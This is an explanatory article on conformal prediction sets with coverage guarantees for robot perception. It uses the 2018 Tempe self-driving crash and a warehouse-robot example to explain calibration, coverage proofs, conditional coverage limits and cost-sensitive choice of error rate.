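# Prediction Sets with Coverage Guarantees in Safety-Critical Robotics

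## Why a robot's single best guess can be dangerous

A prediction set is a set of possible answers that a machine-learning system gives instead of a single best guess. For a robot, the answers may be labels for an object ahead, positions that a moving person could reach, or regions of a map. The designer picks a permitted error rate, say 5 per cent, and builds the sets so that they leave out the true answer no more often than that. The probability that a set contains the true answer is called its coverage. The main technique for guaranteeing coverage is conformal prediction, which uses held-out labelled examples to decide how much each set must include. Robots commonly don't use prediction sets. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) observe in *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* that deep-learning models in robotics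 often output one answer with an unreliable confidence estimate. The rest of the robot then acts on that answer.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, a modified Volvo XC90, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The software was controlling the car at the time. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described in detail what the software did in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 350 feet, and the system tracked her until the collision, but the software misidentified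 her.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, a laser rangefinder) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, several changes | Static or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
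| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The label mattered because the software used it to predict the object's path. The software normally gave a "vehicle" in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. It gave an unknown object, labeled "other", no goal and treated it as stationary. Each change of label also erased the object's tracking history, so the software treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either stationary or moving with the traffic. It never labeled her a "pedestrian". Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, but the software could predict a crossing from their observed velocity as long as it kept that label.

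At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the situation met the system's definition of an emergency, one that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a more abrupt change in braking than the design allowed. Uber had built in a one-second "action suppression", during which the car held back from braking while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because false alarms could have caused unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. No alert sounded when the delay began, and the car covered roughly 19 metres before it ended. With 0.2 seconds left, permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the system was not designed to brake hard only to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and started a plan for gradual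 slowing. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 39 mph.

The classifier alone did not cause the death. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and it listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Uber's later changes suggest that the way its software handled labels also mattered. The revised software kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing midblock, and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the same scene, the new software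 braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

### From an image to a score

The example from here on is a simpler machine, a warehouse robot that drives along an aisle while its camera software labels whatever is ahead as a person, cart or pallet. For one image, the software assigns scores of 0.70 to pallet, 0.18 to person and 0.12 to cart.

These numbers come out of a short calculation. The last layer of the network produces one raw number for each label, the logit, which is higher the better the image matches the label. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

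score for label k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

where z_k is the logit of label k and K is the number of labels. Logits of 1.76 for pallet, 0.41 for person and 0 for cart give exponentials of 5.81, 1.51 and 1.00, which add up to 8.32, and division by that total gives the three scores above. They are all positive and they sum to 1, so they look like probabilities. But nothing in the calculation compares them with how often the network is right. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) has an example from a network that scored whether an image contained a vehicle: its scores obeyed the axioms of probability and yet lay too close to 0 and 1.

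A calibrated probability is one that matches observed frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put the condition formally as

P(predicted label is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If a network is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be right. The expected calibration error measures how far a network departs from this. It is computed by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of predictions in it.

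Guo and colleagues found that a five-layer network of an older design was close to calibrated on a standard set of labelled images, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident. They explain this by the training objective, which improves as the score on the correct label rises. Once the network classifies almost every training image correctly, further training still improves the objective by pushing scores towards 1, whether or not new images justify the extra confidence. In one of their training runs, error on new images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

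That finding is from 2017, and it no longer holds as a general rule that neural networks are overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested newer image models and found them underconfident on images like those in their training data. One of these models, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2 per cent against 81.8 per cent) but had a larger calibration error (0.094 against 0.038). A robot designer therefore cannot tell whether a particular model's scores are too high or too low without measuring that model.

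Temperature scaling, the simplest way to correct miscalibrated scores, divides every logit by one number T, fitted on held-out data, before the softmax step. In tests by Hekler and colleagues, it cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016, although on heavily corrupted images the same kind of correction made another new model's calibration worse than no correction at all. Suppose the warehouse network is overconfident and the fitted T is 2. The scores become pallet 0.52, person 0.26, cart 0.22. The doubt is now easier to see, but the order is the same, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes their order. A robot that passes on only the top label would therefore behave exactly as before.

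Guo and colleagues' condition also covers only the label the network picks. If the warehouse network meets it, then among images where it gives pallet a probability of 0.70, about 30 in 100 show something else. The condition does not determine how many of those 30 show carts and how many show people, which is most of what matters for safety.

### Misses and false alarms

A miss, or false negative, is a real hazard that the system fails to report, such as a person standing in the aisle while the robot keeps moving. A false alarm, or false positive, is a warning or a stop when there is no hazard, as when the robot halts for a stack of pallets. Plain accuracy counts each of these as one error, even though, for a robot working among people, a miss can kill someone and a false alarm usually wastes only some seconds of work.

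False alarms can also cause harm, however, and Uber's engineers had reason to guard against them. A car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. In the year and a half before the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its test vehicles in automated mode, and 25 of them were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car. (The count does not separate out cases of needless braking, so it shows only that the risk of being hit from behind exists.) After Uber removed the one-second delay, it reported no rise in false alarms, but by then it had lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph. Frequent false alarms also wear on the people who work around a machine. The fault in the Tempe design was that it reduced unnecessary stops by withholding braking for a second in every emergency of this kind.

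How much worse a miss is also depends on where the robot operates. Kumar and colleagues point out that a half-hidden object may be harmless clutter in a warehouse aisle but a pedestrian stepping onto a crosswalk in a city. When they trained a robot's path planner to choose its own safety margins, they weighted the penalty for unsafe margins at 2.0 and for the rest at 0.5, a ratio of four to one. The choice of error rate depends on such a ratio, and how a designer should set it is a separate question.

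### What "pallet" leaves out

In the aisle, the camera software passes its top label, "pallet", to the robot's motion planner. Because pallets don't move on their own, the planner keeps the robot at the same speed and routes it close by, which is sensible if the label is correct.

Suppose the network scores a second image 0.98 for pallet and 0.01 for each of the other classes. The planner receives the same label, "pallet", and makes the same plan. The scores that distinguish the two images are discarded before they reach the planner, which is the only component that could use them. If the score for "person" were calibrated, 18 of every 100 images scored like the first would show a person, and a robot that met ten such images in a shift would treat a person as a pallet about twice.

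"Pallet" is the best guess in the sense that no other single answer is more likely to be correct, so the network has not malfunctioned. But picking the most likely label keeps the number of errors low, which is the right aim only if all errors are equally serious.

Relying on a single best guess can be dangerous with maps as well as labels. Kumar and colleagues simulated robots whose sensing was impaired by glass that the laser did not detect, hidden obstacles and drift in their position estimates. In a course of narrow passages, a planner with no margin for uncertainty succeeded in 72 per cent of trials. With a fixed margin computed by conformal prediction, it succeeded in 85 per cent but took longer routes.

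Without any new theory, an engineer could make the robot slow down whenever the score for "person" exceeds 0.10. This would be better than passing along only "pallet", but the engineer wouldn't know how often the robot would still miss a person. An overconfident network may give a real person a score of 0.03, while with another network the same threshold may make the robot slow down for every second pallet. To find the miss rate for a threshold, the engineer has to test it on labelled examples the network has not trained on.

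### Passing on a set

Conformal prediction starts from there. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, divides calibration methods in general into those that correct the confidence in one predicted class and those that return a collection of possible classes with a specified probability that the true one is among them. On the warehouse image a method of the latter kind might return {pallet, person}. If α is the permitted error rate, the promise is

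P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α,

with a threshold computed from calibration data, that is, from labelled examples kept out of training. The guarantee is distribution-free: it requires no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution or about the quality of the network, though it does require the new case to resemble the calibration examples in a precise sense. A poor network still gets its coverage, and pays for it with large sets. The probability is also an average over all the cases the robot meets, so 95 per cent coverage overall does not by itself mean that the robot will recognise 95 per cent of people.

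Other ways of estimating uncertainty are older in robotics and still widely used. A Bayesian neural network, one of five families of methods in the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), averages its predictions across a probability distribution over its internal weights. A deep ensemble consists of several separately trained networks, and disagreement among them indicates uncertainty, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes. Neither method provides a distribution-free coverage guarantee. Ensembles also need several network passes per image, and *ELLIPSE* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, calls the resulting delay prohibitive in real time. Conformal prediction can be combined with either method because it can build prediction sets from any model's scores.

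A prediction set is useful only if it changes what the robot does. The robot can warn people by sounding an alarm or alerting an operator when the set includes "person". It can restrict its motion by slowing down and giving an object whose set is {pallet, person} as much room as it would give a person. It can also ask a human to look at the image and decide. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys work on the first two responses under the names online monitoring and safe control.

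The Uber car had a version of all three responses: an audible alert, a plan for gradual slowing, and an operator whose job was to step in. Each depended either on the path predicted from one label at a time or on a distracted person noticing the danger unprompted. The NTSB's timeline lists the labels the software chose but no scores for the ones it rejected, so we can't tell from it whether a prediction set would have included "pedestrian" early enough. But if the planner had received the set {vehicle, bicycle, other} for those four seconds, that set would at least have been a reason to slow down before the software settled on one label.

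## How calibration produces a prediction set with a coverage guarantee

Split conformal prediction uses the calibration data to compute a single threshold that determines which labels stay in the set, and so whether the warehouse robot receives {pallet} or {pallet, person}. "Calibration" here means adjusting how many labels the robot keeps. It leaves the network's outputs unchanged, accurate or not, so the word has a different meaning than in "calibrated probability".

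*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces conformal prediction to a 1998 paper by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik and a 1999 paper by Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders, with related statistical work dating from the 1940s. The original method uses every example for both training and calibration, so the model must be refitted for each candidate label, which is far too slow for a large neural network. In 2002, Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version, which trains the model once and keeps separate examples for calibration. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes this as the most widely used form.

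### From labelled images to a threshold

The procedure has four steps.

1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Give each example a nonconformity score, a number that is higher the worse the true label fits the network's output. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true label.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest. The threshold q is the score in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
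4. For a new image, compute the score of every possible label, and keep each label whose score is at most q.

The "probability" in step 2 is the raw softmax output.

Suppose the warehouse team labels 19 images by hand and accepts an error rate of α = 0.10. (All the warehouse numbers are illustrative.) If an image shows a person and the network gave "person" a probability of 0.57, that image scores 0.43. Sorted, the 19 scores are

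0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.13, 0.17, 0.21, 0.26, 0.30, 0.36, 0.43, 0.50, 0.58, 0.67, 0.76, 0.85, 0.94.

Here k = ⌈20 × 0.90⌉ = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 0.85. A label therefore stays in the set if the network gives it a probability of at least 0.15. The table applies this rule to the two images that gave the motion planner identical input when it received only the top label.

| Image | Label | Probability | Score | In the set? |
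|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Pallet | 0.70 | 0.30 | Yes |
| First | Person | 0.18 | 0.82 | Yes |
| First | Cart | 0.12 | 0.88 | No |
| Second | Pallet | 0.98 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Second | Person | 0.01 | 0.99 | No |
| Second | Cart | 0.01 | 0.99 | No |

The planner now receives {pallet, person} for the first image and {pallet} for the second, so it can slow down only for the first.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, expresses this rule as a statistical test. A candidate label's p-value is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as high as the label's own score, all divided by n + 1. The label stays in the set if its p-value is greater than α. On the first image the p-values are 10/20 = 0.50 for pallet, 3/20 = 0.15 for person and 2/20 = 0.10 for cart, so cart only just drops out. Some designers may want to pass the p-values to the planner along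 with the set, because they show whether an excluded label barely failed or was never plausible.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only that the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Formally, if Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁ are the examples, each an image with its true label, their joint distribution is the same under every reordering. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition, but so do some dependent draws. If the team picks 20 frames at random, without replacement, from a log of 5,000, the frames are exchangeable even though each draw changes what is left for the next. Nineteen consecutive frames of one pallet followed by a frame from another aisle are not exchangeable. A new season or camera can also break the assumption.

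Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores, Sₙ₊₁ the score of the true label on the new image, and q the threshold. The robot doesn't know which label is true, but it compares every label's score with q and includes the labels that score at most q. So the true label is in the set exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q.

Now sort all n + 1 scores together, and assume for the moment that no two are equal. Because the examples are exchangeable and the network was fixed before anyone looked at them, Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions. It is at most the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when it lands in one of the first k. Therefore

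P(true label is in the set) = k/(n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

With 19 calibration images, the probability is 18/20, or exactly 90 per cent. Rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1), so coverage can't exceed the target by more than that unless some scores are tied, which can raise coverage further but can't lower it.

The "+1" in the formula for k counts the new image. With 20 calibration images and a target coverage of 90 per cent, the formula gives k = ⌈0.9 × 21⌉ = ⌈18.9⌉ = 19. The new score has 21 possible positions among the calibration scores, and 19 of them are at or below the 19th smallest score, so the coverage is 19/21, about 90.5 per cent. Without the "+1", k would be 18. Only two of the 20 calibration scores, or 10 per cent, would exceed the threshold, but the coverage for a new image would be 18/21, about 86 per cent.

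The proof also shows why the network must not train on the calibration images. A network usually fits its training images better than new ones, so the calibration scores, and therefore the threshold, would be too low.

### What a poor network costs

The argument does not depend on the quality of the network. If the network outputs random numbers, each wrong label has the same 90 per cent chance of passing the threshold as the true label. The sets then have the correct coverage but are useless, because they contain 2.7 of the three labels on average. Angelopoulos and Bates likewise note that with random scores, a set is a random sample of the labels, large enough to reach the required coverage.

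A network can also be confidently wrong. Suppose it gives "pallet" 0.98 and the other two labels 0.01 each for every image. If at least two of the 19 calibration images show a person or a cart, the two highest scores are 0.99 and the threshold becomes 0.99. Every set then contains all three labels, so the robot would have to treat everything in the aisle as a possible person.

Coverage therefore does not require temperature scaling. Scaling may still be worthwhile, because it changes how scores compare across images and so can change which images get the large sets. The designer should fit T on examples outside the calibration data.

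A poor network usually produces larger sets, but it can also produce small sets that are unsafe. Suppose only one of the 19 calibration images shows something other than a pallet. The constant network then gets a threshold of 0.02, and the robot receives {pallet} every time. In an aisle where 95 per cent of images show pallets, these sets would be right 95 per cent of the time but miss every person. Average coverage does not reveal this failure because people appear in a smaller share of images than the permitted error rate.

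### Choosing the score

Any score gives the same coverage guarantee, but the choice of score determines how useful the sets are. Angelopoulos and colleagues call it the most important decision in applying the method. Angelopoulos and Bates note that using 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the correct label gives the smallest sets on average, but tends to cover hard groups of cases too little and easy ones too much. This is a serious drawback for a mobile robot, because a half-hidden person is a hard case.

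Adaptive prediction sets (APS) score each label by adding its probability to those of all the labels ranked above it. On the first warehouse image, the scores are 0.70 for pallet, 0.88 for person and 1.00 for cart. If the probabilities were exactly right, adding labels from most to least probable until their probabilities totalled at least 0.90 would give at least 90 per cent coverage on every image. The probabilities aren't exactly right, so the designer replaces 0.90 with a threshold computed from the APS scores on the calibration data.

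In the version that Angelopoulos and Bates describe, the robot adds labels until their running total reaches the threshold, and it includes the label that reaches it. If the threshold were 0.95, the first image would get all three labels, because pallet and person total only 0.88. The second would get only {pallet}, which has a probability of 0.98. The doubtful image gets a larger set than under the simple score, so the robot will probably slow down more often.

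Regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty to the score of each label ranked below a chosen position, and the penalty grows with each further rank. When a network distinguishes hundreds of classes, this keeps out many unlikely labels that APS would include. A warehouse network with three labels has few such labels to remove. Both methods tend to spread errors more evenly across images, but they guarantee coverage only on average, not for each image.

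The simple score can also produce an empty set. If a very accurate network lowered the threshold to 0.40, an image with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 would have no qualifying label. An empty set never contains the true label, so it counts as an error, and a robot should treat it as an unidentified object rather than as a clear aisle.

For positions, the same four steps produce a region. The score can be the distance between a worker's predicted and actual positions. If the 18th smallest of 19 such distances is 0.4 metres, the prediction set is a disc of radius 0.4 metres around each new prediction. That radius is the same for someone standing at a shelf and someone running. Dividing each distance by the software's estimate of its error partly fixes this, because the disc is then larger where the estimated error is larger.

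### What the 90 per cent averages over

In *Elements of Conformal Prediction for Statisticians*, Sesia and Favaro (2026) say the guarantees are exact for finite samples but need careful interpretation because they are typically marginal. A marginal guarantee averages over the calibration set, the new input and its true answer (*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, 2026).

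The 90 per cent coverage is an average over calibration sets, so coverage at a particular warehouse may be higher or lower. A warehouse calibrates its robot once and then uses the same threshold for thousands of images. If the 19 calibration images happened to be easy, the threshold will be too low until someone recalibrates.

That coverage follows a known distribution when the examples are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties. Replace each calibration score with the proportion of future cases whose true label would score lower. These proportions behave like n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the coverage of the threshold is the k-th smallest of them. The k-th smallest of n such numbers has a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1:

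coverage for one calibration set ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k),

with mean k/(n + 1) and variance k(n + 1 − k)/[(n + 1)²(n + 2)].

For n = 1,000 and α = 0.10, k is 901 and coverage follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution. Its mean is 0.900 and its standard deviation is about 0.0095, so coverage usually lies between 88 and 92 per cent. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 calibration examples enough for most purposes. With the 19 warehouse images, the distribution is Beta(18, 2) and the standard deviation is 0.065. About one in twelve such calibration sets would give the robot coverage below 80 per cent.

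The guarantee fixes only the mean coverage across possible calibration sets. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) identifies the lower tail of the coverage distribution as the measure of how often a calibration set gives unusually low coverage. Even with 1,000 examples, nearly half of all calibration sets give coverage slightly below 90 per cent. A designer who needs to know that a particular robot reaches 90 per cent has to calibrate with a smaller α.

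Vovk gives a formula for how much smaller. To keep the error rate of one calibration set at or below E with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to run the method at

α = E − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For E = 0.10, δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the formula gives an α of about 0.061. Vovk calls it somewhat crude, and his exact version, which uses the binomial distribution, allows an α of about 0.085. The designer then has 95 per cent confidence that the robot's coverage is at least 90 per cent, though the sets are somewhat larger. This guarantee is more useful for a machine than the usual one, and only the choice of α has to change. It assumes that examples are independent, which is a stricter condition than exchangeability.

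### The smallest usable calibration set

The threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, so k can't be larger than n. Rounding up doesn't affect this condition, because n is a whole number:

(n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which rearranges to α(n + 1) ≥ 1, and so n ≥ 1/α − 1.

Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10 per cent requires at least 9 calibration examples; 5 per cent requires 19, 1 per cent requires 99 and 0.1 per cent requires 999. With fewer examples, no calibration score is high enough to serve as the threshold, so the prediction set must include every label to keep the guarantee.

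With this minimum number of examples, the threshold is the largest calibration score. If the warehouse team asked for α = 0.05 with its 19 images, k would be 19 and the threshold 0.94. Cart, with a score of 0.88, would be added to the first image's set, which would then contain all three labels. One badly misjudged or mislabelled image would then determine how the robot behaves. The labelling work also grows quickly as the allowed error rate falls. To leave out the true answer at most once in 10,000 images, the team needs at least 9,999 labelled examples, all exchangeable with the images the robot will meet.

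### Why no method can promise coverage for every image

A person standing in front of the robot has little use for an average over all images. The guarantee that would help is conditional coverage:

P(true label is in the set | image = x) ≥ 1 − α, for every image x.

Angelopoulos and Bates show the difference with a population split into groups of 90 and 10 per cent. If the sets always contain the true answer for the larger group and never for the smaller one, marginal coverage is 90 per cent. In the warehouse, the larger group could be images from well-lit aisles and the smaller one images from a dim loading bay. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95 per cent of patients but could be wrong for every patient under 25.

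People sometimes mistake a guarantee of average coverage for a guarantee about each individual case. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) criticises a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that recommended conformal prediction as a source of reliable advice for all individual patients. Conformal prediction doesn't provide that, and no useful method can without further assumptions.

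Barber and colleagues credit this impossibility result to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. The argument is roughly as follows. Suppose a method had 90 per cent coverage for every image, whatever the data distribution, and let x be an image so specific that the calibration data will almost certainly contain nothing like it. Suppose also that two warehouses differ only in that images in a tiny region around x always show pallets in one and people in the other. Calibration data from the two would almost certainly look the same, so the method would treat x the same way in both. To reach 90 per cent coverage at x in the warehouse with people, it must include "person" at least 90 per cent of the time, so it must do so in the warehouse with pallets as well.

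The same reasoning applies to "cart" and "pallet". Each label must appear in the set at least 90 per cent of the time, so the average set contains at least 2.7 of the three labels, which is no better than a network that outputs random numbers would achieve. When the answer is a number rather than a label, such as a worker's position along an aisle, the prediction interval has infinite expected length. The result applies to inputs that have zero probability of recurring exactly. The number of possible digital images is finite, but a robot will hardly ever see the same one twice, so the problem remains in practice.

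The argument depends on allowing the label to change abruptly around x. If the designer assumes that similar images have similar distributions of labels, some methods approach conditional coverage as the amount of data grows. But then the guarantee is no longer distribution-free, and it holds only in the limit.

Barber and colleagues study a weaker requirement, which is coverage for every group of cases that makes up at least a share δ of the population, without naming the groups beforehand. Running the ordinary method at an error rate of αδ meets this requirement, because even if all the errors fell within one group, that group's error rate could not exceed αδ/δ = α. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the designer would have to ask for 99.5 per cent coverage overall. That makes the sets very large, and Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do essentially better on the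 expected length of prediction intervals.

### Coverage for groups chosen in advance

Calibrating separately on groups defined in advance can guarantee coverage for each group. For the warehouse, the team could sort its calibration images by location and compute one threshold for the aisles and another for the loading bay. The robot would then use the threshold for its current location. If the data within each group are exchangeable, the rank argument applies to each group separately, so coverage is at least 1 − α in each location.

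Vovk proves this for any fixed division of the examples into categories. He motivates it with a predictor that has an advertised error rate of 5 per cent but is wrong for 10 per cent of men and no women. The division can even use the true label, which gives class-conditional coverage, such as a guarantee for persons alone.

Each group needs enough calibration data. Suppose 40 of 1,000 calibration images come from the loading bay. Forty is well above the minimum of 9 for α = 0.10, but coverage in the bay has a standard deviation of about 0.046, nearly five times as large as for all 1,000 images. Splitting the bay further by time of day and type of object would soon leave groups with too few images to calibrate. The guarantee also covers only the groups specified. If the real difficulty is reflective clothing, separate thresholds for the aisles and the bay may not help.

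Testing can find some of these gaps. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest measuring coverage separately in each group on fresh labelled data and reporting the lowest figure. They also suggest grouping cases by the size of their prediction sets, which doesn't require guessing in advance where coverage is low. This second check is especially informative for a robot, because the robot drives fastest when the set contains a single harmless label. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 test images get one label, 200 get more, and 900 of the 1,000 sets contain the true label. If all 200 larger sets contain the true label, all 100 errors fall among the 800 single-label sets. Coverage for those sets is then 87.5 per cent, below the 90 per cent that the designer asked for.

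## Choosing the error rate when a miss costs more than a false alarm

So far the warehouse team has set α at 0.10 or 0.05 because those values are familiar. To justify a value, it has to compare the costs of the two kinds of error. Let c_miss be the cost of driving on when a person is ahead, and c_FA the cost of stopping when nobody is there. Suppose for now that the robot can only stop or drive on, and that a correct decision costs nothing.

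### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that the object ahead is a person. Driving on then costs p·c_miss on average, and stopping costs (1 − p)·c_FA. Stopping is the cheaper action when

p·c_miss > (1 − p)·c_FA, which rearranges to p > c_FA/(c_FA + c_miss).

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) gives the same threshold as the optimal rule of binary decision theory. The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a needless stop, so the team can measure the harm of a miss in needless stops. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 needless stops, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent.

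The table applies the rule to the two warehouse images, on the assumption that the network's scores are calibrated probabilities.

| Cost of a miss, in needless stops | Stop if P(person) exceeds | First image (0.18) | Second image (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | Drive on | Drive on |
| 10 | 9.1% | Stop | Drive on |
| 100 | 0.99% | Stop | Stop |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | Stop | Stop |

With α = 0.10, the prediction set for the second image was {pallet}, and the robot kept its speed. But if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the expected loss from driving on is equivalent to 10 needless stops, compared with 0.99 for stopping. At that ratio, a 90 per cent prediction set containing only "pallet" is a poor reason to keep going.

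The rule requires probabilities that are calibrated near 0.1 per cent, where calibration is very hard to check. Among 10,000 images that each have a 0.1 per cent chance of showing a person, about ten will show one, but the count could easily be 5 or 15 by chance. An overconfident network might give "person" a score of 0.0005 on images of which one in 200 shows a person. The robot would then drive on at an average cost of 5, when stopping would have cost about 1. The expected calibration error would not reveal this, because it uses only the confidence in the top label. The rule also requires costs that the people affected can agree on, and reaching that agreement is harder than the arithmetic.

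### 95 per cent coverage with every person missed

Prediction sets don't require calibrated probabilities, but ordinary coverage gives every error the same weight. Suppose a robot has 10,000 encounters in a month, 100 of them with people. Marginal coverage of 95 per cent permits 500 errors, whether they include all 100 people or are all pallets mistaken for people. If missing one person is as bad as 1,000 needless stops, the missed people in the first case are as bad as 100,000 needless stops, while the second case has only 500.

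A network that finds pallets easier than persons will drift towards the first case. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, a preprint about screening molecules for new drugs and not about robots, explain this with a simple identity. Overall coverage is the average of the coverage for each class, weighted by how common the class is. If overall coverage is exactly on target, then

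target − coverage for the rare class = (common share/rare share) × (coverage for the common class − target).

In the warehouse, pallets and carts outnumber persons 99 to 1. If overall coverage is exactly at the 95 per cent target and coverage for pallets and carts is 95.5 per cent, coverage for persons is 45.5 per cent. If coverage for pallets and carts rises to about 95.96 per cent, coverage for persons falls to zero.

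The preprint reports the effect on four sets of molecules, with a coverage target of 90 per cent. The last two columns are for class-conditional calibration, the fix described below.

| What the model predicts | Share of rare class | Rare-class coverage, ordinary | Rare-class coverage, class-conditional | Average set size, ordinary to class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking of an enzyme | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 to 1.23 |
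| Entry into the brain | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 to 1.26 |
| Toxicity in a cell test | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 to 1.49 |
| Toxicity in clinical trials | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 to 1.75 |

Overall coverage on the brain data was 90.2 per cent, so a team that checked only that figure would have seen nothing wrong. Two quite different kinds of model, a graph network and a chemical language model, also fell well short on the rare class, at 63.3 and 72.4 per cent. The figures in the last row are rough, because each test split held only about 28 toxic compounds. The identity also explains less than the preprint suggests. It gives 63.6 per cent for the brain data, close to the measured 64.8, but it requires the measured coverage of the common class, so the rarity of a class does not by itself determine the size of the shortfall.

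Singh and colleagues found the same pattern in sensor records from Scania trucks, where 1.7 per cent of cases were failures of the air pressure system. Ordinary prediction sets built from gradient-boosted decision trees, with a 90 per cent coverage target, covered only 0.8 per cent of those failures.

### A separate threshold for persons

The team can calibrate separately by true label, just as it could for the aisles and the loading bay. This is class-conditional calibration, also called Mondrian conformal prediction. Each label gets its own threshold and, if the team wishes, its own α. When a new image arrives, the robot compares the score for "person" with the threshold from the person images and the score for "pallet" with the threshold from the pallet images. It doesn't need to know the true label first, because it tests each label against that label's own threshold. For persons, the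 guarantee becomes

P("person" is in the set | the object is a person) ≥ 1 − α.

On the truck data this raised coverage of failures from 0.8 to 89.8 per cent.

Suppose the team wants to miss at most 1 per cent of people, and the highest score among its calibration images of people is 0.996. "Person" then stays in the set whenever the network gives it a probability of at least 0.004, so the second image's set becomes {pallet, person}. A robot that stops whenever the set includes "person" now stops for both images.

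A lower error rate requires more labelled data. For an error rate of 1 per cent, the team needs at least 99 labelled examples of people. If one encounter in 100 involves a person, that means recording roughly 9,900 encounters. With exactly 99 examples, the threshold is the highest score among them, and the 1 per cent is only an average over calibration sets. If the images are independent, about one such set in seven gives a miss rate above 2 per cent. To have 95 per cent confidence that this particular robot misses no more than 1 per cent of people, the team needs 299 examples and must still use the highest score as the threshold.

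The team can shorten the wait by collecting images of people separately. The rank argument relies only on comparisons among images of people, so the guarantee holds whether people appear in one encounter in 100 or one in 10. But the people in the calibration images have to resemble those the robot will meet, so images of volunteers standing upright in good light are not enough.

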